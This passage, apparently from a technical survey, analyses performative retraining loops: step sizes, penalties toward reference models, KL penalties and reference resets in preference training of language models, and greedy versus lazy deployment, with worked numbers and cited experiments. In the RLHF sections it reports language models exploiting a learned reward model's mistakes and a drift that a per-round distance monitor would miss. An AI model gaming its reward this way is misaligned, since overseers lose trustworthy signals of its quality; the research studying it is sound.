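The problem also occurs without feedback. In *Robust Stochastic Approximation Approach to Stochastic Programming*, Nemirovski, Juditsky and colleagues (2009) minimise x²/10, whose curvature is 0.2, with steps of 1/k. More than 1% of the initial error remains after a billion steps, whereas steps of 5/k reach the minimum immediately. Self-reinforcing feedback has the same effect as low curvature. The analysis of greedy deploy uses γ − εβ where the ordinary theory uses the curvature γ.

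Multiplying the step by 1/(1 − b) fixes this. The slow loop then takes steps of 10/k instead of 1/k. The multiplier becomes 1 − 1/k for any b below 1, and the noise averages out, leaving a typical error of σ/((1 − b)√k) after k updates. The scale doesn't have to be exact. With steps of C/k, the squared error falls at the 1/k rate as long as C is above 1/(2(1 − b)), which is 5 for the slow loop. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey has this inequality reversed, which would allow the 1/k steps that freeze the model.

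Mendler-Dünner and colleagues build the correction into their schedule:

ηₖ = 1 / [(γ − εβ)k + 8L²/(γ − εβ)].

Here L limits how quickly the typical size of a single-point gradient grows with distance from the best fit. In the slow loop, L = 1 and γ − εβ = 0.1, so the steps are 10/(k + 800). The numerator is large enough to prevent freezing, while the 800 in the denominator keeps the early steps small. Without noise, this schedule reduces the initial error to a tenth in about 7,200 updates.

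The early steps matter because a schedule that works for one loop can fail badly in another. If a team used 10/k in the overshooting loop, the error would grow by a factor of 69 billion over the first 19 updates before it started to fall. With 10/(k + 800), the first step is only 0.012, and the overshooting loop settles. But even with this schedule, the error barely shrinks if b is much closer to 1 than the team believes. If b is 0.99, the error again eventually falls like k^−0.1.

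In *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Machine Learning*, Bach and Moulines show that with fixed data and a step size of C/k at update k, convergence can be arbitrarily slow if C is too small, and the error can explode early on if C is too large. They recommend steps that shrink more slowly, together with averaging over past models.

This is safer when b is uncertain, as steps of 1/√k illustrate. In the slow loop, without noise, they cut the error tenfold in about 150 updates. In the overshooting loop, the error first grows about sevenfold over three updates, then dies out by the sixteenth. This schedule settles both loops without an estimate of b, though the noise fades more slowly than with well-scaled steps of C/k. The runaway loop still diverges, because changing the schedule cannot make its multiplier smaller than 1.

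### Steps for a moving target

Steps that shrink toward zero are a poor choice if the outside world keeps changing. In the earlier drift example, the slow loop stays 10 behind the moving stable point with full retraining. With a constant step η, the lag becomes 10/η, which is 100 for η = 0.1. If the step shrinks toward zero, the lag grows without limit.

Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, calculate how to balance noise against lag. For a constant step, they show that the expected squared error is at most a constant times the sum of three terms:

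(1 − μη)ᵗ × (starting distance)² + ησ²/μ + (Δ/(μη))².

μ is the curvature, σ² is the variance of the gradient noise, and Δ is how far the target moves per round. The first term fades with time. A smaller step reduces the noise term but increases the drift term. Unless the drift is so fast that the largest permitted step is best, the best constant step is proportional to (Δ²/(μσ²))^(1/3). A target that moves eight times as fast therefore calls for a step four times as large. To get there quickly, a team can begin with a larger step and lower it in stages to this value, but not to zero. Cutler and colleagues extend these results to data that respond to the model, provided that the feedback is weak enough for a unique stable point to exist.

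Lee and Zrnic find a similar weakness in greedy deploy with steps of order 1/t. Their bound guarantees that the model's average performative risk approaches that of the current stable point only if the stable point's movement per round shrinks faster than 1/t. For full retraining and repeated gradient descent, it is enough that the movement shrinks to zero, however slowly. They don't know whether greedy deploy performs worse or whether a better proof would remove the stricter condition.

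Lauand and Meyn (2024), in *Revisiting Step-Size Assumptions in Stochastic Approximation*, note that constant steps are the most common choice in practice, while theorists prefer shrinking ones. Drift is a good reason to use constant steps. But Lauand and Meyn warn that constant or very slowly shrinking steps can introduce a bias that prevents fast convergence when successive data points depend on one another.

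### Gradient steps in a credit-scoring simulation

Perdomo and colleagues also tried gradient steps in the credit-scoring simulation described earlier. The bank uses logistic regression on ten features. Applicants shift three of them (credit utilisation, open credit lines and real estate loans) by ε times the weight the model gives each one, in the direction that lowers their predicted risk. This changes the features the bank sees but not whether the applicants default. A penalty on large weights gives the loss a curvature γ of at least 0.054.

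Like full retraining, gradient steps converged at small values of ε and diverged at large ones, but took more rounds to converge. None of the values of ε met the condition in the paper's theorem on gradient steps, so the theorem did not guarantee convergence in any of the loops.

The divergence at large ε doesn't show that smaller steps would have failed. The step size was 2/(β + γ), a standard choice for problems without feedback. In the simple loop, where β = γ = 1, this formula gives η = 1, which is full retraining. When Perdomo and colleagues repeated full retraining with only two features, the model oscillated at large ε. This suggests overshooting, which a smaller step might have prevented.

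Mendler-Dünner and colleagues later ran greedy deploy in the same simulator, with one applicant per update. The threshold γ/β was about 0.011. At ε = 0.001, greedy deploy did better than lazy deploy, which makes many updates between deployments. At ε = 100, roughly 9,000 times the threshold, their step-size formula would have given negative values, so they removed ε from it and chose the scale by trial and error. Greedy deploy then did much worse than lazy deploy.

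### Signs that a step is too large or too small

The change between successive versions is a poor measure of whether a loop has settled, because a tiny step makes the change small however wrong the model is. A team should also log the gap between the deployed model and the best fit to its latest data, which it can measure every round by fully retraining a model without deploying it. In the simple loop, this gap is (1 − b) times the distance to the fixed point, whatever the step size.

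| Gap from round to round | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Changes sign every round and grows | Step too large | Reduce the step |
| Changes sign every round and shrinks | Mild overshooting | Reduce the step slightly to settle sooner |
| Keeps its sign and shrinks very slowly | Step too small | Increase the step, or stop shrinking it |
| Keeps its sign and levels off above zero | Outside drift | Increase the step if noise allows |
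| Keeps its sign and grows | Runaway feedback or accelerating drift | Measure b; if it is above 1, use another method |
| Changes sign irregularly without growing | Sampling noise | Reduce the step or use more data per update |

With a constant step, the ratio of successive gaps, m, estimates the error multiplier, and b = 1 − (1 − m)/η. In the slow loop with η = 0.1, the ratio is 0.99, which correctly gives b = 0.9. But an error of 0.01 in the ratio shifts the estimate of b by 0.1, so a measured ratio of 1.00 would suggest that the loop has no fixed point. Smaller steps make b harder to estimate from the loop's own history, so a team has more need of randomised comparisons to distinguish a slow loop from a runaway one.

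## Penalising distance from a reference model

A penalty on distance from a fixed model can stop a runaway retraining loop, which smaller steps cannot do, but it also changes where the loop settles. Practitioners use "regularisation" for three penalties that behave quite differently under retraining. One pulls each new model's parameters toward zero, one pulls the model toward a fixed reference, such as the version from before launch, and one pulls it toward the last deployed model.

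### The three penalties in the simple loop

When θₜ is deployed, the best fit to the data is 1 + bθₜ. Suppose the team uses squared loss and adds the penalty λ(θ − r)², where r is the reference model. Apart from a constant due to noise, the new model minimises

(θ − 1 − bθₜ)² + λ(θ − r)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives

θₜ₊₁ = (1 + bθₜ + λr)/(1 + λ).

The penalised fit is an average of the best fit and the reference r, with weights 1 and λ. The error multiplier is b/(1 + λ) and the fixed point is (1 + λr)/(1 + λ − b). The loop settles when |b| < 1 + λ, so any loop settles if λ is large enough. The penalty toward zero is the special case r = 0.

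For the pull toward the last model, put θₜ in place of r and write κ for the weight:

θₜ₊₁ = (1 + (b + κ)θₜ)/(1 + κ).

The multiplier is (b + κ)/(1 + κ). Once the model stops moving, the penalty is zero, so the fixed point stays at 1/(1 − b). The update is the same as a partial step with η = 1/(1 + κ), so it cannot stop a runaway loop either.

The table lists the error multiplier for each loop, followed by the value at which it settles.

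| Penalty | Overshooting loop, b = −3 | Slow loop, b = 0.9 | Runaway loop, b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward the last model, κ = 3 | 0; settles at 0.25 | 0.975; settles at 10 | 1.125; never settles |
| Toward zero, λ = 1 | −1.5; never settles | 0.45; settles at 0.91 | 0.75; settles at 2 |
| Toward zero, λ = 3 | −0.75; settles at 0.14 | 0.23; settles at 0.32 | 0.38; settles at 0.4 |
| Both, κ = 1 and λ = 1 | −0.67; settles at 0.2 | 0.63; settles at 0.91 | 0.83; settles at 2 |

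The last row shows why a team might want two penalties. The pull toward zero alone settles the overshooting loop only when λ is above 2, and a pull that strong shrinks every prediction. Adding a pull toward the last model removes the overshooting without moving the fixed point any further. The pull toward zero then only has to stop the runaway, which takes a smaller λ.

A loop that settles under a fixed penalty settles somewhere other than a stable point. In the runaway loop with λ = 1, the model ends up predicting 2 while visitors watch for 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4. In general, the outcome differs from the prediction by λ(θ − r) in every round, and more data will not remove this difference. Anyone monitoring calibration should expect it and not mistake it for drift.

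The choice of λ matters most just above the point where the loop begins to settle. In the runaway loop, λ = 0.5 gives no fixed point, λ = 0.6 gives a fixed point of 10, and λ = 1 gives 2. A team that picks the smallest penalty that appears to work will therefore get a large and fragile prediction. If the aim is to recover the watch time of 1 that the video would earn without the model's influence, the right weight for self-reinforcing feedback with r = 0 is λ = b, but the team has to know b to choose it.

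### Errors inherited from the reference

If the reference is wrong by some amount, the fixed point moves by that amount times

λ/(1 + λ − b).

For b = 1.5 and λ = 1 this factor is 2, so a reference that is one minute too high makes the settled prediction two minutes too high. The factor is above 1 whenever b is above 1, whatever the weight, so the feedback amplifies the reference's errors in exactly the loops that need a fixed reference to settle. A heavier penalty brings the factor closer to 1 (1.2 for λ = 3 and 1.06 for λ = 9), but the model then learns little from new data. With λ = 9, one extra minute of real appeal raises the prediction by only 0.12 minutes.

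The factor is smaller in the other loops, at 0.91 in the slow loop with λ = 1 and 0.43 in the overshooting loop with λ = 3.

The age of the reference therefore matters. Suppose the slow loop has run for five rounds without a penalty, reaching 4.10, and the team then adopts that model as its reference with λ = 1. The loop settles at about 4.6, compared with 0.91 for a reference of 0. If the team waits until the loop has reached its stable point of 10 and adopts that model instead, the penalty has no effect and the prediction stays inflated at 10.

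Updating the reference brings the original instability back. Suppose a team lets the runaway loop settle with λ = 1, makes the settled model the new reference, and repeats. Starting from 0, the references are 0, 2, 6, 14 and so on, because the inheritance factor of 2 now multiplies the error at each update. The loop still looks stable between updates. In a loop with b below 1, the same procedure converges to the ordinary stable point, so the updates remove the penalty's bias without causing a runaway.

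### Recovering a ranking instead of a level

A penalty toward zero makes the predictions too small, but it may still put them in the right order. Hardt proves this for a model that predicts watch times for many videos. Let f*(x) be the quality of video x, α > 0 the strength with which quality affects watch time, and h(x) the deployed prediction. The average watch time is

αf*(x) + bh(x).

Retraining with squared loss plus λ times the squared prediction converges to

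αf*(x)/(1 + λ − b)

from every starting model, provided that |b| < 1 + λ. This is quality multiplied by a constant, so the ranking is right however large b is. If b is positive, λ = 2b always suffices, and each round then at least halves the remaining error.

Even when quality and feedback vary from round to round, two loops with different starting models converge to each other, as long as the largest feedback coefficient stays clearly below 1 + λ. The penalty also helps the model keep up with drift. In the earlier drift example, λ = 1 cuts the slow loop's lag behind its moving fixed point from about ten rounds to under two.

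Hardt's proof has two main assumptions. The first is that the response is affine, meaning a constant plus a multiple of the deployed prediction, as in the formula above. The second is that deployment may change how often each kind of case appears in the data but doesn't remove any kind completely. A platform that stops showing low-ranked videos violates the second assumption, because it no longer collects the watch times it needs to correct its predictions for those videos. The penalty must also apply to the predictions. Ordinary weight decay penalises the parameters instead, so its result depends on which cases the model has made common.

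When b differs between videos, a penalty can correct a wrong ranking. In the earlier example, the prediction for a video with merit 1 and b = 0.9 settled at 10, while the prediction for a video with merit 2 and b = 0.5 settled at 4. With a penalty toward zero and λ = 1, they settle at 0.91 and 1.33, which is the right order. Any λ above 0.3 is enough to correct the ranking in this example. But a penalty toward the already inflated model, which predicts 10 and 4, leaves both predictions unchanged.

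Hardt also shows that multiplying the penalised result by (1 + λ − b)/(1 − b) gives the stable point of the original loss. This conversion is a bad idea when b is above 1. With b = 1.5 and λ = 1, the factor is −1, so the predictions for two videos with merits 1 and 2 change from 2 and 4 to −2 and −4. The new predictions would come true if deployed, but they rank the better video below the worse one.

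### Normalising the predictions

If only the ranking matters, the team can rescale the predictions to a fixed overall size after each retraining and deploy the rescaled version. The feedback then has no way to build up in scale. Hardt proves that such a loop converges to the ranking by quality under any positive feedback, with no need to choose λ. Treat the predictions for all videos as one long vector and let φₜ be its angle to the vector of qualities, with both scaled to length 1. Then

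tan(φₜ/2) ≤ (b/(α + b))ᵗ tan(φ₀/2).

Any starting direction works except the exact opposite of the right one. In Hardt's example, a click depends 90% on display and 10% on quality. The bound then shrinks by a tenth each round, so the angle may take about 22 rounds to fall tenfold.

In an example of the correction, two videos have merits 1 and 2, and b is 20 for both. The first model ranks them in the wrong order, predicting 0.89 and 0.45 (the squares add up to 1). Visitors mostly follow the display, so the next model predicts 0.87 and 0.50 after rescaling. The small difference in merit keeps adding up, and the better video moves to the top in round seven.

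Normalisation depends heavily on b being the same for every video. If b is 20 for the worse video and 5 for the better one, the rescaled loop settles at about 0.99 for the worse video and 0.12 for the better one, and permanently favours the worse one. A penalty toward zero with λ = 40 ranks them correctly, but its predictions, 0.048 and 0.056, are close enough for noise to swap the order. Hardt extends normalisation to feedback that varies across directions, but only where the feedback doesn't change the direction of the quality vector, as it does in this example.

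### A penalty that lowers the performative risk

In the simple loop with constant noise, the stable point is also the performative optimum. Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, show how a gap opens when the deployed model affects the spread of outcomes as well as their average. Let the average be 1 + bθ as before, and let the standard deviation be σ₀ + σ₁θ. With half the squared error as the loss,

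PR(θ) = ½[(σ₀ + σ₁θ)² + (1 + bθ − θ)²].

Full retraining fits only the average, so it still goes to 1/(1 − b). The optimum accepts some error in the average in return for a smaller spread. The difference in performative risk is

PR(θ_PS) − PR(θ_PO) = PR(θ_PO) × σ₁²/(1 − b)².

The effect is worst in slow loops because of the division by (1 − b)². In the slow loop with σ₀ = 0.5 and σ₁ = 0.1, the stable point is 10, while the optimum is 2.5 and has half the stable point's risk.

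Kabra and Patel derive the penalty toward zero that moves the fixed point onto the optimum. In the notation of the simple loop its weight is

λ* = σ₁(σ₁ + (1 − b)σ₀) / ((1 − b) − σ₀σ₁).

For the numbers above this is 0.3, and the loop does settle at 1/(1 + 0.3 − 0.9) = 2.5. To compute the 0.3, though, a team has to know b, both parts of the spread and the uninfluenced outcome, which is 1 here. Kabra and Patel acknowledge that nobody could apply the formula without good estimates of these.

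The formula also fails if σ₀ is 2 instead of 0.5. In that case λ* is −0.3, so the penalty rewards large predictions. The optimum of −5 is a fixed point, but each retraining multiplies the error by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, so the model moves away from the optimum. The proof shows only that the optimum is a fixed point, which is not enough to establish the theorem's claim that retraining converges to it. Even where the penalty works, the result is steering, since the model predicts 2.5 but the average outcome is 3.25.

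Their other result concerns sampling error. With a fresh batch of N data points per round, full retraining has a noise floor, as constant small steps do. For |b| < 1, the mean squared distance from the stable point levels off at

σ²/(N(1 − b²))

per parameter, where σ is the standard deviation of the data. With σ = 10 minutes and N = 10,000, the slow loop keeps wandering with a typical error of 0.23, against 0.10 without feedback.

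Kabra and Patel prove that this error disappears if the batches keep growing, or if the team pulls each new model toward the last one with a weight of κ = t in round t. The growing penalty lets the batches stay the same size, but it amounts to a step of 1/(t + 1), which freezes the slow loop. A weight of κ = t/10 gives steps of 10/(t + 10), which remove the noise without freezing the model.

### The KL penalty for language models

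For language models, distance between parameters is a poor measure because the size of a parameter change is a poor guide to how much the text will change. Developers instead compare the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to replies. In the usual form of preference training, people choose between pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce replies with a high predicted reward. A penalty keeps the language model close to the reference, which is normally the model from before this training.

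Write π(y) for the probability that the model gives reply y to some prompt, and R(y) for the reward. Training maximises

E[R(y)] − τ KL(π‖π_ref), where KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

and both averages are over replies from π. KL is short for Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the two models give every reply the same probability, and positive otherwise.

The best model under this penalty has a simple formula, which takes three steps to derive.

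1. Define a candidate π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/τ)/Z, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Take logarithms and rearrange: R(y) = τ log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + τ log Z.
3. Put this into the objective. The terms with π_ref cancel, which leaves τ log Z − τ KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π = π*. So the best model is

π ∝ π_ref · exp(R/τ).

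Each reply's probability is its probability under the reference model multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. So a reply that has zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, however high its reward.

Suppose the reference model gives a certain reply with probability 0.1, and that reply's reward is 0.5 higher than every other reply's. With τ = 0.5, training multiplies the reply's odds by e^(0.5/0.5) = e, from 1 to 9 to about 2.7 to 9, which raises its probability to 0.23. If the team trains again with the same reward and the same reference model, the probability stays at 0.23.

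### Resetting the reference

Many developers replace the reference with the latest model from time to time. If they do so every round and train to the optimum each time, the factors multiply. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give the result after t rounds:

πₜ ∝ π_base · exp(tR/τ),

where π_base is the original model. In the example, the reply's probability goes from 0.1 to 0.23, 0.45, 0.69 and 0.86, and after ten rounds it is above 0.999. No single round moved the model far from its reference, so a monitor that checks only the distance to the current reference would have reported nothing unusual. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, put the same fact another way. Ten rounds with resets have the same optimum as a fixed reference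 with a tenth of the penalty.

The danger is greater here than with the pull toward the last model in the simple loop. With squared loss, the model stops changing once it reaches the best fit. A reward only ranks replies, so training keeps making the preferred reply more likely until it has replaced the others. The preferred reply's log-odds rise by the same amount every round, as θ does in a simple loop with b = 1.

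Feedback makes this worse. Let u be the log-odds of the reply, and suppose its reward edge is c + gu, with g positive if people come to like what they see often. A fixed reference with log-odds u_ref gives

uₜ₊₁ = u_ref + (c + guₜ)/τ,

which settles if g is between −τ and τ. With a reset every round, u_ref becomes uₜ and the multiplier becomes 1 + g/τ. This is above 1 for any positive g, so even slight self-reinforcement makes the log-odds grow faster and faster. The fixed reference passes on its errors here too, by a factor of τ/(τ − g).

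The case for resetting the reference model depends on the reward being correct. A fixed-reference penalty has to be weak to let the model improve a lot, and Huang and colleagues show that a weak penalty may fail to protect what the original model could already do. In their example, the original model gives the best reply at least one time in six. During training, the average reward rises steadily while the probability of the best reply becomes exponentially small, after which progress almost stops. Resets permit a strong penalty in each round, and under their conditions the model remains, for most prompts, at least half as likely as the original to give a best reply. The full guarantees cover simplified models that treat a whole reply as one unit. If the reward model wrongly prefers some reply, the same mathematics implies that training will lead the language model to that reply.

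### Experiments with fixed and updated references

When a program can check the answers, a fixed reference mainly hinders learning. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model on reasoning problems in stages. In the second stage, a KL penalty with a weight of only 0.001 pulled the model back until it nearly matched its reference, and its scores on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition stopped improving much. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the KL term can come to dominate the loss late in training. Its remedy is to periodically replace the reference with a recent snapshot and restart the optimiser, so that the model can keep learning with the penalty in place.

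A learned reward is easier to exploit. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts. A large reward model stood in for human judges, and a smaller one, trained on its choices, supplied the reward. They compared a fixed reference model with one reset every 200 steps, tuning the penalty for each. They also tested direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains directly on the preference pairs without a reward model. The table shows how often the large model chose each system's summary over the dataset's reference summary.

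| Language model | Reward model, fixed reference | Reward model, resets | DPO, fixed reference | DPO, resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% | 45.9% | 45.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% | 68.0% | 66.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% | 48.5% | 49.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% | 71.6% | 73.4% |

Resets helped a lot in three of the four runs with a reward model and made little difference to DPO. For Pythia 1B, Ackermann and colleagues also tried weaker fixed penalties and a penalty that shrank on a schedule matching the resets. Neither did as well, so the gain did not come from the weaker total penalty. They suggest that long training between resets moves the model to regions where small changes in its replies barely alter the reward, and that the reward model is more accurate there.

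On a second task, following general instructions, the advantage mostly disappeared. Resets won 17.4% against 16.9% with the smallest model, 27.1% against 27.6% with the middle one, and 49.2% against 52.8% with the largest. None of these runs was a full retraining loop, because the reward model stayed fixed instead of being retrained on the new model's replies.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, did retrain a model on data it had influenced. In each of four rounds they collected preferences on the latest model's replies, trained a new reward model and optimised the language model against it. A 7-billion-parameter reward model again supplied the preferences in place of human judges. The most relevant comparison here is between starting each round from the original model, from the last one, or from a blend of the two most recent starting and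 finishing points.

Restarting each round from the original model was the most reliable method. Models that continued from the last round drifted further from the original each time. After they exploited the reward model's mistakes in the second round, their average true reward stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. Blending improved steadily, but its worst runs did not recover. Restarting discards what the language model learned in earlier rounds, which limits the possible gains.

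This experiment is weaker evidence about the penalty than it may seem. The KL weight was only 0.0001, so the restart itself probably caused most of the effect. The language model was also small, at 410 million parameters, and the simulated judges had fixed tastes, so the loop could change only which replies they compared.

Results for DPO with an updated reference are also mixed. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites a comparison in which the updated reference did better. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) warns that if noisy preferences distort one round's model, using that model as the next reference carries the distortion into the next objective, and further rounds can amplify it. Each round also inherits errors in the simple loop, but here it does so through the updated reference.

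*Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that when an image generator's reference was replaced every 32 training steps, the reference gradually lost its ability to produce good images, and the model in training degenerated with it. The remedy was to let the reference move but limit its distance from the original model. The paper also mentions the option of adding a second KL penalty toward the original. If the penalty toward the last model has weight τ₁ and the penalty toward the original has weight τ₂, a reply with a constant reward advantage Δ settles at its original log-odds plus Δ/τ₂. For example, with Δ and both weights at 0.5, a reply that starts with probability 0.1 approaches 0.23 and never drifts past it. The weight τ₁ affects only the speed of this change, so the team can set the total drift with τ₂ and adjust the speed with τ₁.

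## Retraining less often and in larger batches

A team can also keep its update rule and deploy new versions less often. Waiting lets it collect more data from the deployed model, which makes the next version less noisy. It also gives a slow population time to finish responding. In a self-negating loop, waiting for either reason can bring back overshooting that small or frequent updates had prevented.

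### Collecting more data per deployment

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call the larger-batch strategy lazy deploy, in contrast to greedy deploy, which releases a new model after every data point. Round k has three steps:

1. Deploy θₖ.
2. Collect n(k) data points from D(θₖ), and after each one take a gradient step on a private copy of the model.
3. Deploy the private copy as θₖ₊₁.

The batch in round k contains n(k) = n₀k^α data points, where the team chooses n₀ and α > 0. The step for the j-th data point of a round is 1/(γj + 8L²/γ), so the steps shrink within each round and return to their initial size at the start of the next.

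The data distribution doesn't move during a round, so with enough data the private copy approaches the best fit. Lazy deploy therefore imitates full retraining, and its guarantee needs the same condition, ε < γ/β. If n₀ is large enough, the expected squared distance to the stable point after k deployments is at most roughly

cᵏ × (starting distance)² + constant/k^α,

where c is slightly above (εβ/γ)². The starting error fades geometrically, as under full retraining, while the sampling noise fades only as fast as the batches grow.

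To reduce the expected squared error to δ, greedy deploy needs on the order of 1/δ data points and as many deployments. Lazy deploy needs on the order of 1/δ^(1/α) deployments and roughly 1/δ^((α+1)/α) data points. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the exponent for deployments as α, which would mean that larger batches require more deployments. The table shows how much the numbers of deployments and data points grow when the target squared error is 100 times smaller.

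| Strategy | Deployments | Data points |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | × 100 | × 100 |
| Lazy, α = 1 | × 100 | × 10,000 |
| Lazy, α = 2 | × 10 | × 1,000 |
| Lazy, α = 4 | × 3.2 | × 316 |

These are upper bounds on growth rates and leave out constants. Larger batches can't beat full retraining, and in the slow loop, cutting the starting distance tenfold takes 22 deployments even with unlimited data. Still, the trade often makes sense, because data may be plentiful while each deployment is technically difficult and forces users to adapt again.

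Retraining less often in larger batches is a poor choice for the overshooting loop. With γ = L = 1, a batch of n data points moves the model n/(n + 8) of the way to the best fit. The loop settles only if each retraining moves the model less than half of the way, so it diverges once the batches exceed eight data points. A schedule that keeps increasing the batch size will eventually pass that limit.

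### Greedy and lazy deploy compared

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues first compared greedy and lazy deploy on estimating the mean of a normal distribution. The distribution had mean 10 + εθ and standard deviation 0.1. This is the simple loop with b = ε and a constant of 10. They set the feedback strength ε to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, started at θ = 10, and repeated each run 30 times. Greedy deploy did better when feedback was weak, and lazy deploy with n(k) = k did better when it was strong.

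The step-size formulas explain this. At ε = 0.9 the stable point is 100, so the model starts 90 away from it. After 50,000 data points, greedy deploy is still about 1.4 away because its steps are small. Lazy deploy has made about 316 deployments, enough to remove the starting error, and noise leaves it about 0.013 away. At ε = 0.2 the starting error hardly matters, and most of the final error comes from noise. Greedy deploy averages over all the data and finishes about 0.0008 away. Lazy deploy finishes about 0.006 away because it fits each model almost entirely to the latest batch, which never exceeds 316 points.

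Schedules with a small α made faster progress early on, but those with a large α did better in the long run. Those with a large α also needed far fewer deployments, using 50,000 data points over 53 deployments with α = 2, compared with about 1,800 with α = 0.5.

The credit-scoring runs described earlier followed the same pattern. Greedy deploy was ahead at ε = 0.001, while lazy deploy was far ahead at ε = 100, where a larger α made it faster still. The result at ε = 100 is weaker evidence for waiting than it appears. The researchers located the stable point by running full retraining until it converged, so full retraining could settle the loop even at ε = 100. The two methods also began with the same step size, but greedy deploy's steps kept shrinking while lazy deploy's returned to full size at every deployment, so some of the difference may come from step size rather than waiting.

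When the outside world drifts, lazy deploy has the same kind of guarantee as full retraining. Lee and Zrnic could not establish one for greedy deploy. But they measure time in rounds rather than days, and the world can drift further during a longer round. If the slow loop's constant rises by 0.1 per month, retraining every three months instead of monthly increases the lag behind the stable point from 10 to 30.

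### Populations that respond slowly

So far the data have depended only on the current model. Farina and Perdomo give music platforms as a counterexample, since what people listen to depends on the whole history of recommendations. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, model such a history by letting each round's distribution depend on the previous one:

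dₜ = Tr(dₜ₋₁; θₜ).

The transition map Tr takes last round's data distribution and the deployed model and returns this round's distribution. For instance, a loan applicant adjusts to the bank's new model starting from last year's finances. Brown and colleagues assume that a change of one unit in either input moves the output by at most ε. If ε < 1 and the team keeps one model deployed, the data settle on a distribution that depends only on that model. The goal is to reach a stable pair, which consists of a distribution that stays the same while the model is deployed and a model that fits this distribution best.

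Full retraining in every round converges to a stable pair if ε(1 + β/γ) < 1. With β = γ this means ε < 1/2, whereas the original theorem required only ε < 1. Brown and colleagues show with an example that the stricter limit is necessary. In the example, every outcome equals 1 + εd + εθ, where d is last round's outcome, so each change between models is 2ε times the one before. Waiting for outcomes to settle before retraining would not make this loop converge when ε > 1/2. If the team holds θ fixed, outcomes settle at (1 + εθ)/(1 − ε), so the long-run feedback coefficient is ε/(1 − ε), which is then also above 1.

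An alternative to retraining every round is to keep each model deployed until the data have nearly settled before retraining. Brown and colleagues call this delayed repeated risk minimization. Retraining every round takes on the order of log(1/δ) rounds to come within a distance δ of the stable pair. For the delayed version, they prove a bound of order log²(1/δ), because the number of retrainings grows with log(1/δ) and so does each wait, which lasts until the data are within the final tolerance. Reducing δ from 0.1 to 0.0001 multiplies the first bound by 4 and the second by 16. In the simple loop, a fixed wait would avoid the extra logarithm.

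The delayed version can still need fewer retrainings. Brown and colleagues tested this in the same credit simulator with three groups of 18,357 applicants. One group responded to the current model, another to the previous model, and the last to the model before that. Over 300 rounds at ε = 1, 25 and 75, the bank retrained either every round or every third round, when all three groups were responding to the current model. Retraining every third round took fewer retrainings to converge at ε = 1 and 25, but retraining every round took less time at all three values of ε.

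The slow loop with three such groups behaves the same way. Halving the error takes about 13 retrainings over 13 rounds without waits, or about 7 retrainings over 20 rounds with waits.

At the two lower strengths, both schedules reached high accuracy long before the parameters stopped moving. At ε = 75, accuracy rose much more slowly with waits than with retraining every round. Brown and colleagues had also conjectured that waiting would be fairer to the group that learns about changes last, but they saw no clear advantage for either schedule. At ε = 25, over the first ten rounds, the fastest group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest under retraining every round, and 2.09% more with waits.

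In *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024) applied delayed retraining to reinforcement learning, where a system learns which actions earn the most reward while its users slowly adapt to it. They prove that waiting reduces the number of retrainings, though it may increase the total number of rounds. When the environment reacts only weakly to the deployed system, waiting also allows a weaker penalty. In their simulations, a variant that also trained on data from the waiting rounds converged fastest, even when measured in total rounds.

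### How waiting can destabilise a loop

Another of Brown and colleagues' examples fits the simple loop well. In each round a share s of the population responds to the current model, and the rest stay as they were:

dₜ = (1 − s)dₜ₋₁ + sD(θₜ).

Suppose the team retrains every round. The deployed θₜ is the average of last round's data, so the next model is

θₜ₊₁ = (1 − s)θₜ + s(1 + bθₜ),

and the error multiplier is 1 − s(1 − b). This is the multiplier of a partial step of size s. A slow population damps the loop just as a small step does, without the team having chosen anything.

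Waiting longer between retrainings removes this damping. After m rounds under one model, a share S = 1 − (1 − s)ᵐ has responded, and the multiplier per retraining becomes 1 − S(1 − b). The table uses s = 0.25.

| Rounds between retrainings | Share that has responded | Overshooting loop, b = −3 | Slow loop, b = 0.9 | Runaway loop, b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0 | 0.975 | 1.125 |
| 2 | 44% | −0.75 | 0.956 | 1.22 |
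| 3 | 58% | −1.31 | 0.942 | 1.29 |
| 10 | 94% | −2.77 | 0.906 | 1.47 |
| Until everyone has responded | 100% | −3 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

In the overshooting loop, retraining every round reaches the fixed point immediately. Waiting three rounds between retrainings makes the loop diverge, and waiting for the full response returns the multiplier to its original value of −3. The usual advice to let the data settle before retraining is therefore wrong for this loop.

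The slow loop settles on any schedule. Retraining every round halves its error in about 27 rounds, while retraining every ten rounds takes about 70 rounds but only about 7 retrainings. The runaway loop diverges on every schedule, though more slowly when retraining is less frequent. Its error doubles in about 6 rounds with retraining every round and in about 18 with retraining every ten.

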